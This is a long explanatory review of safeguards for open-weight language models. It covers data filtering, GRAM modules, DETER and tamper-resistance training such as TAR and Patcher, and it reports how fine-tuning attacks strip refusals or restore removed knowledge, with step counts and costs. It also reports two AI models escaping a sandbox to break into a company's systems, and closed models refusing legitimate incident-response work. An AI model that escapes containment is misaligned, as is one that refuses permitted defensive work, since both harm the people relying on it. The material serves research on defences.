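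A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons that does much of the work. GRAM adds a few small blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. If E₁ is the large general block and E₂ to E₅ are modules for four subjects, the layer turns its input h into

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

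Training decides what ends up where, as follows.

1. When the model trains on general text, the general block learns from it. Now and then training also switches on a module at random, so that the general block gets used to working with or without one.
2. When the model trains on a paper about virology, the general block and the virology module predict the text together.
3. The virology module always learns from the result. The rest of the network learns from it only some of the time.
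4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, and most of what the model knew specifically about virology goes with it.

In the main experiment, about half of the text on sensitive subjects could still update the general weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the third step by describing these weights as frozen whenever the model reads such text.

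That experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. With a module deleted, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model that had never trained on it, and it predicted general text nearly as well as before. Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from a single training run, whereas filtering the training data would need 16 runs. The modules also worked together, as the model was as good at virology with all four on as with the virology module alone.

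GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Good labels are hard to get for real training data, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on a forerunner of GRAM, calls getting them at scale the critical challenge for filtering. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. The filter then let unlabelled virology papers through as general text, and the model learned from them. The GRAM model seems to have stored most of what it learned from such papers in the module that already specialised in virology. With its modules deleted, it was as good at the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. So deleting the modules weakened the model's knowledge of these subjects but left a good deal of it in place.

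To test for tampering, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on roughly half a million tokens about the deleted subject. GRAM held up about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. They describe this as a limited attacker and expect at least partial recovery from a bigger attempt. They repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both the handicap and the resistance grew with size. Part of the growth in resistance comes from the test's design, since the attacker's data stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew a hundredfold. The handicap is also relative, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

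Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried GRAM on a frontier model and that it would complicate a developer's training considerably. They measured only how well the models predict text, not what the models can do, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would mix the subjects up again. Some dangerous abilities may also overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

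The developer would have to delete the modules before releasing the weights, because anyone who downloaded a model with a module switched off could switch it back on. The developer would still have the complete model, and someone would have to decide who may use it.

### DETER and training against a subject

Filtering leaves a model without any experience of a subject, and a model can gain experience quickly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train the model to be bad at it. They remove the most medical fifth of the training text, and use the most medical part of what they have removed as material for the opposite of a lesson. After every 50 ordinary training steps comes one suppression step:

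θ′ = Update(θ, ∇L(θ); c × η), where L(θ) = −ℓ(θ)

Here θ and θ′ are the model's weights before and after the step, ℓ is the loss on the removed medical text, and the gradient ∇L measures how a small change in each weight would change L. The update moves the weights in the direction that lowers L, which raises ℓ because ℓ has a minus sign in L, so the model becomes worse at predicting medical text. The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary training step, and c makes the suppression step larger, three times as large in the biggest model. Ordinary training on the remaining text continues between suppression steps and repairs most of the damage to other subjects.

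Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained without a filter. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights. The last column shows how much worse each model had become at biology questions before the attack, measured as the rise in loss on the right answers.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering alone | Damage to biology |
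|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| DETER (document filtering with suppression) | 2.09 million tokens | 20 | 0.59 |

DETER was about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering. Its advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights. Token filtering did worse here than in Rathi and Radford's work, where it was almost nine times as durable as document filtering. Their model was larger, which may explain some of the difference, but it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

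Glarou and Jaggi undid all the safeguards, and they acknowledge that the amounts of text this took are small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. When they ran the attack for longer, DETER's lead over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

### Why 0.10 million and 305 million are both right

Document filtering withstood 305 million tokens in one experiment and failed after 0.10 million in another. The two figures measure different things, so the 3,000-fold difference doesn't mean that filtering was that much weaker in the second experiment.

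| | *Deep Ignorance* | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 6.9 billion | 1 billion |
| Training text | 550 billion tokens | About 20 billion tokens |
| Subject removed | Biology related to biological threats | Medicine in general |
| Test after the attack | Exam questions | Predicting the text of medical papers |
| Meaning of the figure | The attack stopped here, with the model still behind | The model had caught up by here |

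The tests probably account for most of the gap. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style from a few examples, but to answer an exam question it needs the particular fact. The model in *DETER* also had less to catch up with, since the unfiltered model of the same size was trained on only 20 billion tokens, most of them not about medicine. And O'Brien and colleagues concede that a better attack might have succeeded with less data. A developer can learn more from the ratios within one experiment, such as *DETER*'s factor of 20, than from the number of tokens.

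The 24,453 papers in *Deep Ignorance*, each used twice, made 305 million tokens, or roughly 6,200 per paper. If medical papers are about as long, Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering with the equivalent of 16 papers and DETER with about 335. The attacker in the GRAM experiments had about 80. A doctoral student might collect 335 papers for a thesis, and a program could download them in minutes. Collecting 24,453 papers on one narrow subject takes more knowledge of the field, but other researchers had already collected those used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they share the collection with people who register for it.

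### Who can put the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the idea on protein language models, which biologists already use. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as other language models learn from sentences, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and the makers of two well-known biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left data on many viruses out of training as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins in the training data.

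The filter made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins, and it worked better in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins and recovered the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. At the same rates, it would have cost about $15 for a model a fifth of the size. The cost rises with model size but is still far too low to deter anyone, and most of the necessary sequences are public.

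More encouragingly, they found that a model that had seen no proteins from a given family of viruses did not infer them from other families. If this is true more generally, an attacker would need the data, and keeping the most dangerous data out of public databases would make filters much stronger. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access either to such data or to the models themselves. Supporters of the second view, however, hoped to avoid controlling access to whole models.

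Another problem with EleutherAI's hope of stopping people who lack the data is that only one attacker has to succeed. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who has tampered with a model can share it, giving many users a version with weakened safeguards. Someone could also share a model that had regained its missing knowledge, and a novice who couldn't assemble 335 papers, let alone train a model on them, could download it. Tse and colleagues also note that fine-tuning the very largest models takes expensive hardware and skill, which limits who can do it. But a large company, a government or a well-funded group still could, and they are also the most likely to have the data.

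A filter therefore protects best before anyone publishes a version of the model with the missing knowledge restored, and against people who would not know where to look for one. The protection may last longer if the knowledge is scarce, or if nobody with the skill to restore it wants to.

### Biology, hacking and subjects that resist filtering

Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but has not worked well for very narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that a scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents doesn't learn it. Being abusive takes no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anything people write. By the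 same reasoning, filtering should do little against fraud or propaganda, which mainly require writing well.

Even in biology, filtering removes useful knowledge, because the knowledge used to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge used to make weapons. A hospital studying infectious diseases would find a heavily filtered model frustrating. It could fine-tune the model on the missing literature, but an attacker would do the same. Filters also have to work in every language in the training data, and a list of English terms won't catch a paper in Russian.

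Hacking is harder to filter than biology because attackers and defenders need the same skill. Repairing a flaw in a program requires finding it and usually understanding how an intruder would exploit it. A filter could remove manuals for breaking into systems, but the model would still learn to read code, notice mistakes in it and work out their consequences. A good programmer needs those abilities, so no developer is going to remove them. Casper and colleagues list the problem of filtering hacking knowledge as an open question. They also ask more generally whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, which seems likely for hacking.

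GRAM's success with cybersecurity does not show otherwise. Its cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on the subject, and Roland and colleagues tested how well the model could predict the text of other such papers. A model might predict those papers badly and still be very good at finding flaws in software.

Some direct evidence suggests that knowledge of hacking is more entangled with the rest of a model than knowledge of biology or chemistry is. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that made 756 changes to a trained network, each weakening one part, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell in each subject. Among the 586 changes that did little harm to the model's general fluency, a reduction larger than nine in ten of the others was 0.197 in biology, 0.242 in chemistry and only 0.079 in cybersecurity, on a scale adjusted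 for how sure the model had been at the start. The experiment weakened parts of a model rather than filtering its training data, and multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of hacking ability. But if nobody can find a part of the network that holds little besides knowledge of hacking, there may also be no separate body of text that teaches it.

The size of the models tested is another reason for caution. The largest language model in these experiments has 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and it was not competitive with other open models of its own size. OpenAI filtered biological material out of the data for gpt-oss, apparently with little effect, according to a test that Casper and colleagues cite. A developer about to publish a strong model could reasonably filter its data for biology and chemistry, since this is cheap and affects honest users fairly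 little. It could not expect the same from a filter for hacking, which would help less the better the model was at programming.

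## Training models to resist later modification

A developer has to filter data before training starts, and filtering does little to prevent a model from being used for hacking. The alternative is to train the model on unfiltered data and then make it resistant to fine-tuning, so that an attacker who fine-tunes it gains little. Most developers would find this more convenient, since they could apply it to a model they already have.

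Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples, typically 4 to 64, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly.

### Why refusals and unlearning give way

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds to questions about nerve gas, but its knowledge of the chemistry stays in the weights, and a little more training undoes the change. Casper and colleagues report that refusal training and unlearning have both consistently failed within dozens of steps of further training.

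In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to lose or suppress its knowledge of a subject, until its answers on that subject are about as accurate as guesses. According to Tse and colleagues, this obscures the knowledge without removing it, and leading methods have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been there.

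In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied eight such methods to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each version until it scored 60% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. With the best settings for the attacker, this took 20 to 50 steps, compared with 10 for the original model, which started at 48%.

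### TAR and the simulated attack

If fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, a developer can try fine-tuning the model during training and correct whatever goes wrong. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report strong results from this approach on a modern language model, using a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance).

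1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model starts out looking ignorant of the subject.
2. The training program copies the model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. It measures how much of the dangerous ability has come back in the copy.
4. It adjusts the original model's weights so that less would come back next time, while keeping the model's performance on harmless text.
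5. It repeats this 750 times, drawing on several kinds of attack.

In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks knowledge of the dangerous subject. L_retain is low when the model predicts harmless text well and its internal processing of that text has changed little. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. For biology and hacking, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted safety four times as heavily as usefulness.

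For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copy to be as unsure as possible about each next token, and the effect lasted through the whole simulated attack. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, but the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack and recovered soon afterwards. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of 64 further steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and ignores how that shift depends on the starting weights.

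They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average scores on questions about each subject; random guessing would score 25%. RMU is a standard unlearning method.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
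| Chemical weapons | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR did as well on hacking as on biology, which would be an advantage over filtering if the protection extended from exam questions to actual break-ins. It was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. These results are averages over many attacks, whereas a real attacker would keep the one that worked best. TAR also made the model worse at other things. Hardening it for biology lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%.

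### Other researchers' tests of TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of TAR's own tests on the model its developers had published. They used the developers' code and settings and ran each test five times, varying only the random element in training. In all three tests, the best of the five runs brought the biology score back above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The best run matters because an attacker who fails can try again. The developers' published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so they had reported what they saw but had not run the tests enough times.

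The hardened model had also lost far more general ability than the original tests showed. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its programming score fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It often produced gibberish when Qi and colleagues asked it harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On one set of harmful requests outside biology, it complied 32.2% of the time, up from 22.2% before hardening.

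An earlier release of the hardened model scored no better than chance on the biology questions in their usual format. When Qi and colleagues asked it the same questions in a chat format, it got more than 45% right without any fine-tuning. TAR's developers traced a fault in that release to their training data and corrected it, but the episode shows how easily a low test score can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Where TAR did resist fine-tuning, it seems to have done so by disrupting the first steps of the process, and the knowledge was still in the model.

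At the time of these tests, TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. Their paper's current version, which thanks Qi and several co-authors for discussions, claims hundreds. Even that may be generous. In Rosati and colleagues' experiment, TAR lasted 66 steps against the attacker's best settings, while the model with filtered data from *Deep Ignorance* lasted 126. (O'Brien and colleagues found that model still behind after 10,000 steps, but they compared it with an unfiltered model and did not stop at a fixed score.)

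In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues put the best independently confirmed resistance at several hundred steps, while developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of this gap comes from the units, since 300 steps at 64 examples a step use 19,200 examples. But both of TAR's figures are in steps, so the difference in units does not explain its drop from 5,000 to 66.

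### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Developers of defences have mostly chosen their own attacks and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine tampering attacks. Six of these train the model on harmful examples, two train it on harmless ones, and one interferes with its internal state while it runs. For each model and attack, *TAMPERBENCH* tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result.

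The study counted only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Without this limit, some attacks produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to help. The Chinese model Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the ability test when the limit was ignored.

Answers to harmful requests received scores from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, a model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, so larger size did not protect against the attacks.

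Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and published. TAR lowered the worst case the most, by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the ability test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Another defence, CRL, made no difference against malicious attacks, but it lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

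Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the same attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

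TamperBench measures whether a model will help with a harmful request, and does not cover models that lack the knowledge to do so. Its results therefore count against training refusals to withstand tampering, but not against filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

### Longer simulated attacks

One explanation for these failures is that the simulated attacks were too short. TAR trained against attacks of 64 steps, and a real attacker can take thousands. But simulating thousands of steps before every adjustment would take far too much compute.

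*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June by a group mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gets round this by using each simulated attack many times. The method, Patcher, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 training steps it minimises

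α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to give safe answers both as it is and with the attacker's changes added to its weights. Then Patcher simulates a new attack, and it does this 15 times in all. The whole process took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the attack and the defence ran side by side on separate chips.

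The developers tested it mainly on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems, then gave it harmful requests from three standard collections.

| Training before the attack | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
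| Patcher | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Patcher cut the share of requests that got a harmful answer after the attack by roughly half or more, while TAR did worse than no special defence. But the attack used the same kind of harmful examples as the training. When the examples came from a less familiar source, the model trained with Patcher gave harmful answers to 71.4% of AdvBench requests, against 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but going beyond 300 helped little more.

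The paper includes a calculation that suggests why longer simulations help. Let σ be the relative error in the direction in which the defence adjusts the weights. For small adjustments of size η,

σ ≤ η × [M₁ × T_test + M₂ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

apart from much smaller terms. T_test is the length of the real attack and T_train the length of the simulated one, while M₁, M₂ and G are constants that depend on the shape of the losses. The second term disappears when the two attacks are equally long. The first remains and grows with the length of the real attack, which the attacker chooses after the release. This is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a long enough attack will succeed, but it gives no assurance against one either.

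The results for Patcher come from its developers, and TAR's results also looked good until other people tested it. Patcher also protects only the model's refusals and does not remove any knowledge the model already had.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Rosati and colleagues ask whether a better version of such methods could ever be secure. For the simplest kind of training, they start from a standard result on the number of steps, k, that an attacker needs:

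k ≥ (L × d / ε)²

Here d is the distance between the released weights and weights that do what the attacker wants, L measures how sharply the loss curves, and ε is how closely the training has to converge on its goal. A sharper curve forces the attacker to take smaller steps. A trained model is usually close to the weights a fine-tuner is looking for, so d is small. Attempts to enlarge it have failed, which leaves L as the quantity to increase.

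Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, greatly increases L by rescaling some weights and compensating elsewhere, so that the model's answers stay practically the same. Applying it to OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model takes under 15 seconds. At high enough settings, every standard fine-tuning run they tried against it broke down. But they also prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal training speed, with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down.

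Restoring normal speed does not supply missing knowledge, though, so an attacker still has to teach the model any subject it never learned. Casper and colleagues suggest that future methods might borrow from filtering, for example by training for tamper resistance during the original training, much as DETER does with its suppression steps. They also acknowledge that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply from a finished model.

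### What a few thousand steps cost

Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A rough calculation for a model with 8 billion weights gives a similar result, assuming 32 examples of 500 tokens per step and an H100 chip that runs at 40% of its rated speed and rents for $3 an hour.

| Resistance | Steps | Time on one chip | Cost |
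|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unlearning method, as Rosati and colleagues measured it | 30 | 1 minute | 5 cents |
| TAR, in the same experiment | 66 | 2 minutes | 11 cents |
| Roughly the best that independent tests have confirmed | 500 | 16 minutes | 80 cents |
| TAR, as its developers first claimed | 5,000 | 2 hours 40 minutes | $8 |

Eight chips would finish the 5,000 steps in 20 minutes for the same total cost, about $8, so 40 such attempts would cost about $320. Attacking a model ten times the size would cost roughly ten times as much and require more chips to hold the model. If the developers' first claim about TAR had been correct, TAR would have raised the cost of an attack from less than a dollar to about $8.

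Counting fine-tuning steps may overstate the protection. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can influence it without training, using methods that take fewer resources.

If computing is this cheap, the remaining obstacle might be suitable training data, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how large an obstacle that is. It probably depends on what the model has already learned. An attacker who wants to undo refusals needs only dozens of examples. Recovering suppressed knowledge may not require any dangerous text, since Qi and colleagues largely restored the TAR model's score with harmless biology papers. Data becomes a serious obstacle only when the model never learned the subject, which is a result of filtering rather than hardening. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden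 Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that even then, the answers of other, safeguarded models may serve as training material.

### Whom a small cost would stop

Some researchers think hardening is worthwhile even if it makes harmful modification only modestly harder. Rosati and colleagues think slowing fine-tuning is useful against accidents and casual misuse, which they distinguish from attacks by motivated people. CRL's result in TamperBench suggests that hardening can make an honest company less likely to destroy a model's refusals by mistake. Plenty of misuse is also impulsive. Someone who wants to harass a former partner may give up if getting past the model's refusal means renting a chip and learning to train a model. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers have a legal duty of reasonable care, which they may breach if their model is very easy to turn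 to harm.

The opposite view is that such a cost does not stop the attackers who matter, because a person willing to spend months on a biological weapon will not be put off by an evening's computing. Skill might be a bigger hurdle than money, but *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the skill hurdle is shrinking too. If an attacker has a model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance depends largely on cost, and the post calls the present barriers "frighteningly low".

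Qi and colleagues compare a defence to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They want developers of defences to be equally specific about what they have tested. Fifteen minutes is useful to a bank because an alarm may bring the police in that time, but nobody interrupts a person trying to remove the defences from a downloaded model.

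The main disagreement between the two views is whether casual misusers have to do the tampering themselves. For a popular model they usually don't, because they can download a copy that somebody else has already modified. Hardening is therefore most useful for honest users who might break a safeguard by accident, and for obscure models that nobody has modified. A developer could reasonably use it for those purposes if it reduced the model's abilities only slightly, but should assume the safeguard will fail when deciding whether to publish the weights.

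## The case for open release with defences outside the model

A safeguard that costs a few dollars to remove will not stop a determined misuser. Supporters of the third view accept this. They would let weights circulate and try to stop attacks where the attacker needs something besides a model, such as DNA from a supplier or a way into a hospital's network.

### The open letter of July 2026

The technology industry's main statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signers concede that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they deny that this justifies a ban.

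They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Hugging Face ran into this problem the same month, after two OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the company first asked Anthropic's closed models to help investigate. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened.

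Defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse. They may not need public weights, since Anthropic could give vetted security teams a version with looser safeguards. But with public weights, nobody has to apply for access in the middle of a break-in. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open-weight models on their own systems and depend less on a few providers. However, attackers get the model on the same day. That hardly matters if equally strong models are already public, but releasing a much stronger one would increase the threat it helps defenders against.

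The signers also argue that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, as it has made open-source software safer. Outsiders can learn things from weights that they could not learn otherwise. Qi and colleagues could test TAR's resistance to fine-tuning because its developers had published the hardened model. But the comparison with software fails for repairs. People who run a web server will install a fix because the flaw endangers them, whereas a misuser will keep the flawed model. Scrutiny of published weights therefore improves the safety of the next model more than that of the model being examined.

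Their remaining security argument is that a few closed models would be single points of failure, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong.

Fortune (2026) reported 25 signers at the launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August. The signers include Amazon, Meta, Google and EleutherAI, which developed the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI appeared when Microsoft posted a longer list, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

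Many of the signers would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent such chips out. Startups that build on open weights avoid paying frontier prices for every task. The letter also defends distillation, which helps developers of open models catch up. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well because their best models are closed, although both also publish open-weight models. Commercial interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, but researchers with less money at stake have made some of them more carefully.

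### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues observed that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to complement such controls by reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University went further in 2025, advising policymakers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* to reject non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They count unlearning and curbs on fine-tuning among these policies, along with licences to distribute models and bans on open weights. They would therefore reject much of the research on hardening models as well as release approval.

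They doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation policies. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people. They also warn that "reliance on nonproliferation creates brittleness in the face of shocks". If the main defence against an attack is that few people have the model, a single leak of the weights removes it.

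Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they define, following two legal scholars, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. This means preparing before an attack, for example by building early-warning systems and helping software developers use AI to find flaws in their own code. They argue that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. The same types of defence will plausibly work, but more of them may be needed, because a check that is adequate while very few people have the skill to exploit its gaps may fail when many do.

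Narayanan and Kapoor recommend most of these measures however AI turns out. They are more cautious about promoting open models, because that could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government could therefore follow most of their advice without taking a position on open weights.

They have become less confident about defences against hacking. In 2025 they argued that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped companies test their own products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) still makes this argument but adds that AI might take away the defenders' advantage, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. It accepts that restricting access to advanced models might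 help in the short run.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes catastrophic misuse more seriously than they do, but also thinks permanent restriction would fail. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes two things a policy might try to control. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, which take enormous computing clusters to train. The other is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it soon falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

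She calls the time between the first model having a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, or help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. The buffer is only useful if somebody has noticed the danger, so she also wants better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do.

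Toner supports lengthening the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while, so she partly agrees with advocates of staged release. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years.

### Gomes on where restricted users go

Restriction may also move misuse somewhere harder to see. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, "activity migrates from partially auditable environments to ones where oversight is minimal". People turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or foreign providers.

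The evidence for this is mostly indirect. By December 2025, US prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but office workers' use of prohibited chatbots is weak evidence of what terrorists would do. Open release would not obviously solve the problem either, since people who download weights can run them without supervision.

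Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a stronger argument about inequality. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent), and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 of the 101 regions with such processors. A country with no such region can still download a small model, adapt it to its own language and run it on ordinary servers. If it loses that option, it has to send its data to a foreign company.

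*The Open-Weight Paradox* favours more central control than Toner or Narayanan and Kapoor want. Gomes proposes chips that can prove what they have been used for, overseen by an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. One proposed rule would require training runs above a certain size to be recorded, so it would miss the small runs that remove safeguards.

### A biological attack from intention to harm

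Someone who wants to start an epidemic with a known virus could download a model whose refusals a stranger has removed. While this person is only asking the model questions, nobody else can do much to stop them unless an acquaintance becomes worried and calls the police.

The attacker must next obtain the virus, which without a natural sample would require synthetic DNA. Commercial suppliers make this DNA to order, so they learn who is buying and what sequence they want. A supplier can refuse the order and report the customer, whichever AI model the customer used. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a review of more than 200 points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, which found none as promising as DNA synthesis. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic involves DNA synthesis, and a supplier can tell much more about a buyer's intentions from an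 order for part of the smallpox genome than from an order for pipettes.

An attacker who got the DNA would still need equipment, practical skill and perhaps a laboratory's services. Companies that do experiments for hire could check their customers too. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), of the non-profit Sentinel Bio, announce a programme on such companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Sentinel Bio also wants better ways to pass warning signs to the police.

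If all this failed and the attacker released the virus, other defences could only limit the damage. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, attribution and response as separate tasks after prevention. Monitoring could reveal the outbreak early, investigators could trace its source, and hospitals could treat the sick. Vaccines would come later, and probably far later for much of the world. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine coverage against COVID-19, even though that rollout was the fastest in history.

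### A ransom attack on a hospital

Defenders have more chances to intervene in a cyberattack, such as a criminal gang's attempt to extort money from a hospital, but the defence relies on many more of them doing their part.

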